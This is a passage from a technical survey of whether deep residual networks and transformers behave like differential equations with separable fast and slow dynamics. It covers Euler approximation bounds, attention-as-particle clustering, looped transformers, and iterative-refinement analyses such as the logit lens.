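This factor does no harm in practice. With it, the 101-layer network ResNet-101 scored 95.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 77.9 per cent on ImageNet, against 95.5 and 77.8 without it. Now let φ(x, s) be any smooth velocity that agrees with f at the layer times s = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, and let x(s) be the solution of dx/ds = φ(x, s) from the same starting point. Their Proposition 1 bounds the distance between the network and the solution at every layer:

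|x_l − x(l/N)| ≤ C_N (e^L − 1)/(2NL)

L limits how quickly the velocity changes with the state. C_N is the largest value of |∂φ/∂s + (∂φ/∂x)φ| in the region the trajectory passes through. The expression inside the bars is the acceleration, with one term for the changing rule and one for the changing state. Euler's method omits the acceleration because it holds the velocity constant during each step.

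Deeper networks may not follow their equations more closely, because C_N can grow along with the N in the denominator. If φ moves in a straight line from one layer's update to the next in a time of 1/N, it changes at a rate of N(f_(l+1) − f_l). Unless neighbouring layers become more alike as the network gets deeper, this rate grows in proportion to N and the bound does not shrink.

Sander and colleagues give an example in which the distance itself doesn't shrink. Let the weights alternate between +1 and −1, and let f be the square of the weight. Every layer then adds 1/N, so the network moves by exactly 1. If we interpolate the weights in a straight line, each interval takes the weight from +1 through 0 to −1 or back. The average of its square over the interval is

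∫ (1 − 2u)² du = 1/3, with u running from 0 to 1

so the solution of the equation moves by only 1/3. The gap is 2/3 at any depth, even though the weights never exceed 1 in size.

The choice of interpolation causes this gap. The layers have different weights but all compute the same update, so interpolating the updates rather than the weights gives dx/ds = 1, which matches the network exactly. Holding each layer's rule constant over its interval also works. If the updates and their derivatives stay bounded, Euler's usual error estimate applies within each interval, and the total error shrinks as 1/N however different the layers are. But the resulting equation changes its rule abruptly N times, while Haber and Ruthotto's stability condition requires weights that change slowly, and Bousquet and Slotine allow only slow changes from outside. Small updates are therefore enough for an equation to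 approximate the network, but that equation is of little use for separating time scales unless neighbouring layers are also similar.

For linear networks, where f(x, θ) = θx, Sander and colleagues prove that training can keep neighbouring layers similar. If the weights start out small, the initial loss is low enough, and neighbouring layers start within a distance of order 1/N, then their distance stays of order 1/N throughout training by gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. This happens because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same gradient. As N grows, the weights converge to a smooth function of depth. But the proof requires neighbouring layers to start out similar, and ordinary random initialisation draws each layer's weights independently.

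Sander and colleagues also tried to train residual networks with a version of the adjoint method. It stores only the final state and recovers the earlier ones by subtracting updates:

x_l ≈ x_(l+1) − (1/N) f(x_(l+1), θ_l)

The backward step is inexact because it evaluates the update at the later state. For dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.1, the forward step takes 1 to 0.9, but the backward step takes 0.9 to 0.99 instead of 1. Training ResNet-101 on ImageNet failed when the method was used on its 23-block third stage. The failure indicates that the steps are too coarse at a depth of 23, rather than that the weights vary too sharply between layers. This is because the error bound for the recovered states depends on the size and steepness of the updates, not on how alike the layers are. The method succeeded in much deeper networks. Expanding a network with shared weights to 100 blocks per stage and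 letting the blocks' weights diverge raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent.

### Changing the step size of a trained network

Queiruga and colleagues tested whether trained networks approximate differential equations. Shortening a numerical integrator's steps makes it more accurate, and replacing it with another integrator leaves the equation unchanged. A network that approximates an equation should therefore tolerate both changes.

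A network with Euler steps can fit its data perfectly and still give wrong results when the step size changes. If the true system is dx/dt = −x and we observe it once per unit of time, each observation is 0.368 times the one before. A network with step size h = 1 therefore learns f(x) = −0.632x, the average velocity over the whole step. Two half steps with this f give (1 − 0.316)² = 0.468 instead of 0.368. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, evaluates the velocity four times per step and combines the results. If we fit f inside an RK4 step, f is about −1.02x, close to the true velocity, and two half steps give 0.360.

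In their first experiment, Queiruga and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. At the original sampling interval, the Euler and RK4 versions were both accurate. With half the step size, the Euler version drifted far from the true motion, while the RK4 version remained accurate. Velocities learned with RK4 also worked in the second-order midpoint method, and those learned with midpoint worked in RK4. Moving the Euler network's velocity into either of these methods increased the error by orders of magnitude.

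They then built ContinuousNet, an image classifier whose weights are functions of continuous depth. Each weight is a sum of fixed basis functions of time multiplied by trained coefficients. In the experiments the basis functions are constant on equal intervals, so with Euler steps and one interval per layer, ContinuousNet is an ordinary residual network. The classifier has three blocks, and one can change the integrator and the number of steps in each block without retraining. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

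| Trained as | Run as | Steps per block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | the same | 32 | 93.84% |
| ContinuousNet, Euler | Euler | 32 | 93.84% |
| ContinuousNet, RK4 | RK4 | 32 | 93.57% |
| ContinuousNet, RK4 | Euler | 32 | 93.55% |
| ContinuousNet, RK4 | RK4, 3/8 variant | 11 | 93.44% |
| ContinuousNet, RK4 | RK4, 3/8 variant | 6 | 92.28% |

The last three rows all use the weights of the best RK4 run, which originally scored 93.70 per cent. Cutting the steps from 32 to 6 reduced the time for the whole test set from 32.6 to 6.3 seconds. By contrast, the Euler-trained network's error rose sharply when Queiruga and colleagues added or removed even a few steps, and changing the integrator ruined its accuracy. Its weights also varied less smoothly from layer to layer than those of the RK4 network.

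On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, the RK4 network scored 77.99 per cent and a comparable ordinary network scored 79.04. An ordinary residual network thus seems to classify images slightly better without being continuous. Queiruga and colleagues call its resemblance to forward Euler superficial. That is fair for the networks they trained, but these were image classifiers with at most about 32 steps per block.

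### Limits of great depth

Perhaps much deeper networks come closer to an equation. Whether they do depends on how large the updates are and how far they agree with one another. Suppose that each of 100 layers adds +1 or −1, multiplied by some scale factor. The typical size of the total change is then:

| Scale factor | All signs equal | Independent random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1/√N | 10 | 1 |
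| none | 100 | 10 |

If the updates from N layers all point the same way, scaling each by 1/N keeps their total at 1 at any depth and gives an ordinary differential equation in the limit. Independent random updates cancel out almost entirely under this scaling. They need a factor of 1/√N to have a lasting effect, which gives a stochastic differential equation whose trajectory is continuous but has no definite velocity at any moment. The randomness comes from drawing the initial weights. Once these are fixed, the network is deterministic, but the direction of the updates still changes abruptly at every layer.

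Training can move a network away from these simple cases. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured how trained weights vary with depth and found that the limit could be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither, depending on the architecture. In a case that Sander and colleagues summarise, the scale factor is 1/N^α, the weights shrink as 1/N^β, and α + β = 1. If the rescaled weights have a limit, the network approaches a linear ordinary differential equation. Cont and colleagues showed in 2022 that with a factor of 1/√N, the trained weights can converge to a function that is continuous in depth but rougher than the one in Sander's theorem. For two layers separated by a hundredth of the network's depth, the difference in weights may be proportional to the square root of that separation, a tenth, rather than to a hundredth.

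A network with independent initial weights can still approximate an ordinary differential equation if its layers are wide. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) reviews results in which the limiting equation's velocity at each depth is an average over a distribution of weights, and each layer is a random sample from that distribution. A network with L layers of width H differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/L + 1/√(LH). Neighbouring layers can therefore have quite different weights, as long as the distribution changes smoothly with depth. These earlier results assume gradient descent. The 2026 paper studies AdamW, the optimiser used for most large language models, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

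### Smoothness across the layers of trained transformers

Language models appear to meet the requirement of small steps but not the requirement of a smooth path. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measures the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the first and last layers turn it by almost a right angle, and the middle layers each turn it by roughly 26 degrees for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Most of the remaining tokens are the first in their documents, and these hardly move in the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer falls roughly as 1/depth, as the differential-equation reading predicts.

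This scaling counts against the idea that depth provides time for settling. With a step size of 1/N, adding layers divides the same total time into smaller steps without extending it. A difference that decays at a rate of 3 falls to 4.2 per cent of its initial size over 30 layers and to 4.9 per cent over 300. The angles measure the size of the updates, not rates of decay, but if the decay per layer shrinks in the same way, a deeper model gives its fast modes no more time to die out than a shallow one.

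On a smooth path, successive updates point in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues found large angles between them, so the velocity changes direction considerably at every layer. Without a reference case, they did not consider this decisive, so they also examined how the loss depends on depth. In about 200 published training runs, the part of the loss due to limited depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. This is compatible with smooth dynamics, because the error of Euler's method falls as one over the number of steps. To test whether the path is smooth, they trained small residual networks to imitate a deeper one. When the deeper network had independent weights in each layer, the loss fell as 1/depth. When it had the same weights in every layer, and hence a smooth path, the loss fell as 1/depth early in training but nearly as 1/depth³ later. They conclude that most layers in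 language models do similar work and average out one another's errors, and that a smooth path is the less likely explanation.

The weights vary more smoothly across layers than this suggests, at least in some directions. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) compares the strongest direction of each weight matrix with that of the corresponding matrix in the next layer, using a score that is 1 for parallel directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, most matrices that read from the residual stream have similar strongest input directions in adjacent layers, and matrices that write to it have similar strongest output directions. The matrices that compute attention's values show little of this similarity.

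Jeong and colleagues traced the effect in 16-layer networks trained on MNIST. The score for the weights rose from 0.04 to 0.96 during training, although each layer started with independent random weights. Without residual connections it reached only 0.36, because neighbouring layers no longer received similar gradients. Without the nonlinear function it reached only 0.26, even with residual connections. This last result appears to conflict with Sander and colleagues' theorem about linear networks, but the theorem assumes training by gradient flow, whereas Jeong and colleagues used the optimiser Adam. In a linear network, one can change the coordinates between layers without changing what the network computes, so nothing keeps the layers' directions aligned. Adam drifts among these equivalent sets of weights, while gradient flow does not.

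Layers can score high for the strongest direction and still differ greatly in the others. When Jeong and colleagues weighted all directions by their strength, the same network scored only 0.25. This may explain how adjacent layers can share a leading direction while their updates point in very different directions. For aggregation, it would mean that a few directions persist across layers while most of the rule changes.

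In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) generated all of a transformer's weights as functions of a continuous layer index. Their model matched or outperformed ordinary transformers across various configurations and datasets. A transformer's weights can therefore vary continuously with depth without hurting performance, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such weights.

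## Models that apply the same rule at every step

The simplest way to keep a rule smooth across depth is to use the same rule at every step. The model is then autonomous, so it has fixed points and modes in the ordinary sense, and the theory of fast and slow variables applies to it much more directly than to a standard transformer. Mathematicians have studied an idealised form of attention with a fixed rule, and several groups have trained transformers that reuse their layers.

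### Attention as attraction between particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles that move on a sphere and attract one another. If x_i is the position of token i, a vector of length one, then

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j a_ij x_j)

a_ij = exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k exp(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩)

Here ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the cosine of the angle between tokens i and j. The attention weights a_ij are larger for closer tokens, and the sharpness of attention, β, sets how much larger. The projection P_i(y) = y − ⟨x_i, y⟩x_i removes the part of the pull that would move token i off the sphere.

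The model leaves out much of a real transformer. It sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity at every depth, and it has one head and no MLP. Every token interacts with every other, including later ones. The only normalisation is the restriction of tokens to the sphere. Time is continuous and unbounded.

Raising β slows the attraction between two tokens, and slows it much more when they are far apart. At β = 4, each token moves towards the other at a speed of 0.185 when they are 30 degrees apart and 0.018 when they are 90 degrees apart. At β = 10, the speeds are 0.104 and 0.000045, so the nearby tokens move nearly 2,300 times as fast as the distant ones.

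In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point, whatever the value of β. In simulations, this happens on two time scales. The tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly.

### How long the clusters last

A state that lasts a long time without being permanent is called metastable. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the clusters are metastable if the tokens start out in well-separated groups. Suppose that each of n tokens starts in one of several small caps on the sphere, where a cap of size ε contains the points whose cosine with its centre is at least 1 − ε. Double the size of every cap, and let α be the largest cosine between points in two different caps. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/16 and

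1 − α − 8ε − (1/β) log(2n²/ε)

to be positive and to stay clear of zero as β grows. There are then two times, T₁ and T₂, with

T₁ ≤ 2n e^(8εβ) + e n λ β²/(β − 1)

T₂ ≥ (ε/n) e^((1−α)β)

No token leaves its doubled cap before T₂. Between T₁ and T₂, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most 2e^(−λβ), where λ can be any constant up to a little below 1 − α.

For five tokens with ε = 0.01, α = 0 and λ = 0.5, a sharpness β of 20 guarantees that the tokens in each cap have gathered by time 193 and that the caps stay separate until at least time 970,000. At a sharpness of 30, the first bound rises to 321 and the second to about 21 billion. The time that the caps stay separate thus grows exponentially with β. The bound on the gathering time can also grow exponentially if the caps are too wide, but Geshkovski and colleagues think this bound is looser than necessary.

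In the proof, the long wait comes from the weak attention between caps. A token's cosine with itself is 1, and its cosine with a token in another cap is at most α, so the attention weight between them is at most e^(−(1−α)β). All outside tokens together therefore pull with a strength of at most n e^(−(1−α)β). The tokens inside a cap can only pull its outermost member inwards. To escape, that member's cosine with the centre must fall by ε, which takes at least (ε/n) e^((1−α)β).

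This is a fast-slow split of the kind Simon and Ando described. The coupling between groups is weak, each group settles internally, and the groups persist. The exponential in the attention weights makes the coupling small whenever groups of tokens are far apart, so nobody has to put small numbers into a matrix by hand. On a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues aggregate the system explicitly by replacing tokens that have come close together with one heavier particle, and they show that for carefully chosen starting points the energy rises in steps as β becomes large. The energy stays flat while the clusters barely move and jumps when clusters merge.

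Many tokens placed at random on a circle rarely satisfy the requirement of separate caps. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, start from such random positions, with a very large number N of tokens and a slightly simpler normalisation of the weights. The tokens are then almost evenly spread, with random unevenness of about 1/√N. One regular pattern in this unevenness grows faster than all the others and comes to dominate. On the circle, its number of peaks grows like √β, so making attention four times as sharp roughly doubles the number of peaks. Bruno and colleagues prove that the pattern then persists over times of order log N. In simulations, it collapses into one cluster per peak. The proof does not guarantee an exponentially long wait before the clusters merge.

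In a simulation by Geshkovski and colleagues with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, the tokens had gathered into two clusters by about time 9, and one cluster left its cap at about time 356. If a layer counted as one unit of time, a 93-layer model would form clusters but stop long before their slow merging became visible, so the merging would play no part in its output.

Tokens also gather to some extent in ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model that uses the same weights in all 24 of its layers. It has several heads and MLPs, so most of the simplifications above don't apply to it. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it a paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the cosines between the tokens. More pairs approached a cosine of 1 from layer to layer, and running 48 layers instead of 24 strengthened the effect. The test used a single paragraph and provides evidence only for the fast stage.

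In a standard transformer, the exponential still makes some tokens nearly independent of one another within a layer. But each layer has its own queries and keys, so two tokens can interact strongly in one layer and hardly at all in the next, and learned values can push tokens apart as well as together. The clusters also consist of tokens rather than features. One vector can represent a whole cluster, but it has as many entries as the vector for a single token. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a few aggregate variables could replace the thousands of numbers in one token's residual stream.

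### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers many times. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, now known as Huginn. A few layers first encode the text. The looped block then starts from a random state and receives the encoded text on every pass. A few final layers turn the result into a prediction. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the model.

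Geiping and colleagues tracked how far each token's state was from its value after 128 loops. Many tokens converged to a fixed point. Others, such as the "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, went into orbits, and some, which they call sliders, kept drifting in one direction. The states of a question's key words converged slowly. When they restarted the model from different random states, the same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared. The long-run behaviour therefore depends on the text, which the model receives again at each loop, rather than on the starting state.

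*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that the starting state loses its influence exponentially fast if every mode at the fixed point decays. Larger updates can make the state orbit instead of settling. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), a toy loop with eight numbers spirals into a fixed point when its gain is 0.25 and circulates without settling when the gain is 0.8. We cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether it will settle or circulate. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) found that networks with the same design, objective and accuracy could behave in qualitatively different ways, depending strongly on their initial weights.

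Even when tokens settle, they settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged when its state changes by less than 2 per cent per loop. Later tokens can reach this point before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and convergence time is only 0.14. Simon and Ando's theorem requires a single moment at which the whole state has finished its fast motion, and with such varied convergence times there may not be one. A measure that tests one group at a time, such as severability, could still apply.

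A loop usually contains several different layers, so the rule changes from layer to layer but repeats on every loop. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four looped language models on maths questions. In three of them, each layer's output approached its own fixed point, so the state went through the same cycle on every pass. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Ouro does not feed the text back in at each loop, and randomly initialised 12-layer models needed this repeated input to be stable, whatever type of normalisation they used. In three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones, the largest eigenvalue of the loop's linear part was between 0.45 and 0.52. That part alone would roughly halve a disturbance on each pass, but the attention and MLP updates also affect the actual rate.

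Blayney and colleagues also found that one pass through the loop often goes through the same stages as the full depth of an ordinary transformer. In the converted models, each pass repeats the middle stages. A standard transformer therefore corresponds to roughly one pass through the loop. Fast convergence over ten loops is evidence about models that repeat most of their computation ten times, which a standard transformer never does.

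Running more loops does not always help. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares versions of a coding model trained with different numbers of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the version with one loop scored 43.0 per cent, the version with two scored 64.4 per cent, and the version with three scored 27.6 per cent. The paper attributes this pattern to a trade-off between the gain from each extra loop and a drawback that the model's design introduces at every loop boundary. Huginn kept improving for much longer on some tasks. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

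### Small steps are not slow modes

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) describe what looks like the separation that aggregation needs in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer model of about the size of GPT-2 with three loops, around layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 passes. They also kept changing direction, with a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65 between successive steps late in training. The state then moved much farther on its way to the next loop. Pappone and colleagues call the small steps refinement and the large moves a slow drift.

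The measured ratio of the move between loops to the average step within the preceding loop is well above one, but this compares distances, not rates of decay. Suppose the first step in a loop has size 1 and each later step is half as large as the one before. The average over ten steps is about 0.2, so a move of size 1 into the next loop gives a ratio of about 5, even though nothing in the system decays slowly. Running the loop for twenty steps would roughly double the ratio without changing the first ten steps. The result is evidence that the state settles quickly within a block whose weights stay fixed, but it does not show that a slow variable survives from one block to the next.

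*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) directly measures decay rates in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a small looped transformer that solves puzzles and stops when its state stops changing. For each Sudoku puzzle, Park and Rusch located the fixed point that encodes the correct solution and computed the Jacobian there. They kept the cases in which the slowest mode oscillates. This mode changes sign at almost every step, so the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other as it approaches.

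Let u be the coordinate of this slow mode and e the rest of the displacement from the fixed point. Near the fixed point,

u_new = S u

e_new = A e + B u

If A alone governed e, e would decay quickly. But u keeps driving e through the coupling B, so e decays at the slower rate of u. Aggregation relies on the same effect, in which the fast variables stop moving independently and follow the slow one. To test this, Park and Rusch took a state near the fixed point, halved or removed u, and ran the unchanged model from there. The rest of the state responded almost exactly as the linear equations predict.

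The slow mode in FPRM is often strongly dominant by the ratio of decay rates, but removing its contribution only reduces the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations. What remains is still slow, unlike in the four-state chain, where the slow mode takes 228 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its size and the fast modes take five. Both FPRM settling times are also longer than the depth of any standard transformer mentioned so far.

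The model also needs the mode before it reaches a stable answer. Halving the alternating motion before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 13.1, but halving it afterwards had no effect. Park and Rusch then built a looped model, QRR, in which certain rotations of the state cannot affect the answer. QRR has no comparably dominant slow mode, yet it solved 97.9 per cent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 91.5 per cent for FPRM. A model evidently does not need a dominant slow mode to do this kind of reasoning well.

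### Models with a slow part built in

A designer can also impose two speeds. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model (HRM) with a low-level module that updates at every step and a high-level module that updates once every T steps. The low-level module is supposed to settle while the high-level state stays fixed, much like the equilibration of fast variables in Iwasaki and Simon. The high-level module then takes one step, which changes the state the low-level module settles toward. Over N cycles the model makes NT steps, and Wang and colleagues argue that these changes keep it from converging too early.

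The two speeds do not seem to account for the model's success. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) replaced the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer module that updates at every step. It performed as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They note that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, had also found that a plain transformer performs similarly. In Park and Rusch's comparison, a simplified successor with a single network of 7 million parameters solved 75.7 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles, while HRM, with 27 million parameters, solved 55.4 per cent.

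Park and Rusch also measured HRM's modes. The slowest spirals towards the fixed point, turning about 4 degrees per step. Removing its contribution shortens the median settling time from 768 to 672 layer evaluations. HRM therefore has a slow mode, but Park and Rusch did not test whether it belongs to the high-level module.

In contrast, Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, adapted HRM to ordinary text and compared this two-speed model with a model of the same size, about 1.2 billion parameters, that repeats a single block. The two-speed model reached a loss of 4.18 (lower is better), while the single-block model stayed near 7.6 in five runs. Han attributes the difference to the two speeds, but the two-speed model also has a gate that limits how much the state changes at each step, and it receives the encoded text at every step, so the comparison may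 not isolate the effect of speed. With identical training settings, a standard four-layer transformer did slightly better than the two-speed model, with a loss of 4.70 against 4.90.

The model in Gao's *Attention is just another name for coupling?* (2026) separates its time scales along the text rather than through the layers. It averages blocks of P tokens, applies attention to the averages, and adds the result back to the individual tokens through a gate that starts closed. The slow state can change at most once every P tokens, which fixes the ratio of the two time scales at 1/P. (Gao's opening equations multiply the slow variable's rate of change by this small factor. The usual convention is to multiply the fast variable's rate of change by it, so read literally, the equations make the "slow" variable fast.) With the default settings, each round applies two layers to the slow state and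 one to the fast state, so the slow state is not the slower of the two through the layers.

Gao fixed the ratio because training had not preserved it in an earlier version. That version learned how quickly its slow state should forget, and during training the state's memory shrank to about two tokens. In the version with the fixed ratio, the gate stayed closed, and the model performed no differently from one with the connection switched off. These were tiny models trained on only 500,000 tokens, so a larger model might make better use of a slow state. Still, a standard transformer has no module that updates less often than the rest, and every layer can write to every entry of the residual stream. Training would therefore have to create and preserve any slow variable in depth, and in Gao's earlier version it did not preserve one that was built in.

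## Layers as successive corrections to one estimate

The layers of an ordinary residual network have different weights, but they could still all refine an estimate of the same quantity. In this interpretation, which researchers call iterative refinement, each layer receives a rough estimate and passes on a slightly better one. The state would then consist of an estimate that persists and an error that decays, which is the kind of split between slow and fast motion that aggregation needs.

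### Refinement within a stage

*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) argues that the blocks within a stage of a residual network refine the same estimates, where a stage is a run of blocks whose states all have the same size. On this account, called unrolled iterative estimation, the first block of a stage gives a rough value for each feature, and the later blocks improve these values without changing what the features stand for. A new level of representation begins only where the network changes the size of the state. On the older view of deep learning, each layer computes a new and more abstract representation, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. The paper argues that this cannot be right for residual networks, because removing a single layer usually does little damage.

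To make this exact, let a_k be the value of a feature after block k, and let A be the value towards which the stage is converging for the same input. The estimates are unbiased if, on average over all inputs,

E[a_k − A] = 0

Subtracting the same condition for block k − 1 gives E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0. This difference is the block's update, so each update must average to zero over the data. A block that raises a feature for some images must therefore lower it for others.

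Successive estimates can also be combined to reduce the error. If an old estimate has an error variance of 4 and an independent new one has a variance of 1, the best weighted average gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and has a variance of 0.8. Greff and colleagues use this rule to derive the highway network, a relative of the residual network in which a learned gate sets the weights for each feature. Plain residual blocks have no gate, and they performed worse than gated layers in one small language model. The comparison used perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better. The model's perplexity was 92.6 with ordinary layers at a certain point in the network, 91.3 with residual layers there, and 79.1 with gated layers. Greff and colleagues suggest that the task required replacing some features outright, depending on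 the others, rather than refining them.

Greff and colleagues tested the unbiasedness condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. In the first three stages, the average error stayed close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has only three blocks, underestimated its features. They also show the image patches that most strongly activate one filter. After the first block of a stage, the top nine patches show three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine are reflections, so the filter becomes more selective without switching to a different feature.

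The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows A, so a test needs a substitute, and the natural one is the output of the stage's last block. The error then reaches zero at the last block whatever the blocks do. A number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each of nine steps is typically 3 away from its final value at the start, 2 away after five steps, and 0 away after nine. Its average error is zero throughout. This random walk meets both of the test's requirements, although none of its steps corrects anything.

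### Updates that point against the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement without an unknown target. For them, an update refines the state if it lowers the loss. Let L(x) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to the state x. If the last update is small, a first-order expansion gives

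L(x_N) ≈ L(x_(N−1)) + f_(N−1)(x_(N−1)) · g_(N−1)

where g_j is the gradient of L at x_j, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Expanding L(x_(N−1)) in the same way, and continuing back to block i, gives

L(x_N) ≈ L(x_i) + Σ_j f_j(x_j) · g_j, with j running from i to N − 1

Training lowers the left side, and can do so by making the dot products on the right negative. Each update then points into the half of the space where the loss falls. A block cannot compute this gradient when it runs, because the gradient depends on the correct answer. But training favours weights whose updates tend to point into that half.

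The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update. For L(x) = x²/2 and a starting value of x = 1, the gradient is 1, and the approximation breaks down like this:

| Update | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.095 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −3 | −3 | +1.5 |

All four updates point against the gradient, but the last one overshoots so far that the loss rises. A negative dot product is therefore weak evidence that a block making large updates lowers the loss.

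Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between each block's update and the gradient in four networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was negative for every block, on both training and validation images. In the two deepest networks, it was most negative in the late blocks. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, while later blocks changed it much less. This difference was milder in the other two, which have extra layers between stages. The first-order argument therefore works for the late blocks but fails for the early blocks with the largest updates. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mainly build new representations and later ones refine them.

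They then looked at which images the late blocks help. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would switch its classification between correct and incorrect. Over the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, overall accuracy barely changed, but each block corrected a substantial share of the borderline images. The loss on images that were already correct increased, however, and the last block raised the loss on the test set as a whole.

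If the late blocks all make the same kind of correction, one should be able to repeat or share them. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block 20 extra times, and the state exploded unless they scaled down the update. With scaling, accuracy on the 51 borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of about five images, but the test loss increased. Sharing weights during training worked less well. When they gave all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage the same weights, the state and gradients exploded before training began, and the trained network was less accurate than its unshared counterpart on both training and validation images.

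Giving each repetition its own normalisation settings, with a small initial scale, fixed most of this. The repaired network had a test error of 6.62 per cent, compared with 6.99 per cent for an ordinary network with about as many parameters and 6.13 per cent for the unshared network, which had three times as many. The late blocks therefore seem to do similar work, but not similar enough for a single fixed rule to replace them without adjustment.

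Exact gradient steps on a fixed loss would separate time scales on their own. Near a minimum, the step x_new = x − ηg multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size and c is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With η = 0.1 and curvatures of 5 and 0.2, the factors are 0.5 and 0.98, as in the two-number example. But an exact gradient step has a cosine of −1 with the gradient, and in the last block of the 110-layer network the cosine was about −0.1. An update with that cosine has only 1 per cent of its squared length along the gradient. The cosine does not determine whether the rest of the update settles, grows or does something unrelated to this loss.

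The figure is smaller still in a language model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia-6.9B. In every one of its 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. This alignment is still far beyond chance, because the vectors have 8.4 million entries and only 5 per cent of random pairs of that length have a cosine below −0.0006. Transformer updates therefore consistently point towards a lower loss, but at most 0.25 per cent of their squared length lies along the gradient. This helps explain how successive updates can all lower the loss and still be separated by the large angles that Liu and colleagues measured.

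### The logit lens

A transformer's state has the same size at every layer, so its whole depth could count as one stage, with a prediction of the next token as the estimate. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, found a simple way to look at that estimate. One saves a token's residual stream after layer l, applies the final normalisation to it, multiplies it by the model's output matrix W, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. This method, the logit lens, differs from the full model in only one respect:

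model's scores = W norm(x_l + all later updates)

logit lens = W norm(x_l)

The result is the prediction the model would make if every later update were zero.

nostalgebraist applied it to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token. The first layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. Somewhere in the middle a reasonable guess appeared, and the later layers adjusted it. After the words "model with 175", for instance, an early guess was "million". The final prediction was a comma, and the text actually continued with "billion". The readings thus converge on the model's own output, whether or not it is correct.

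The estimate does not always converge gradually. In another test, the text mentioned people who "say plasma" and then repeated the phrase up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers. The state at the first "plasma" had preserved the word unusually well, so the information was available at an earlier position all along. The late change looks more like retrieving the stored word than improving a rough guess.

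A network could rotate its coordinates at each layer and still compute the same output, but the logit lens would show nonsense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual addition preserves the coordinates by default, and training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. For example, the penalty is 100 for one change of size 10, but only 10 in total for ten changes of size 1.

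### The tuned lens

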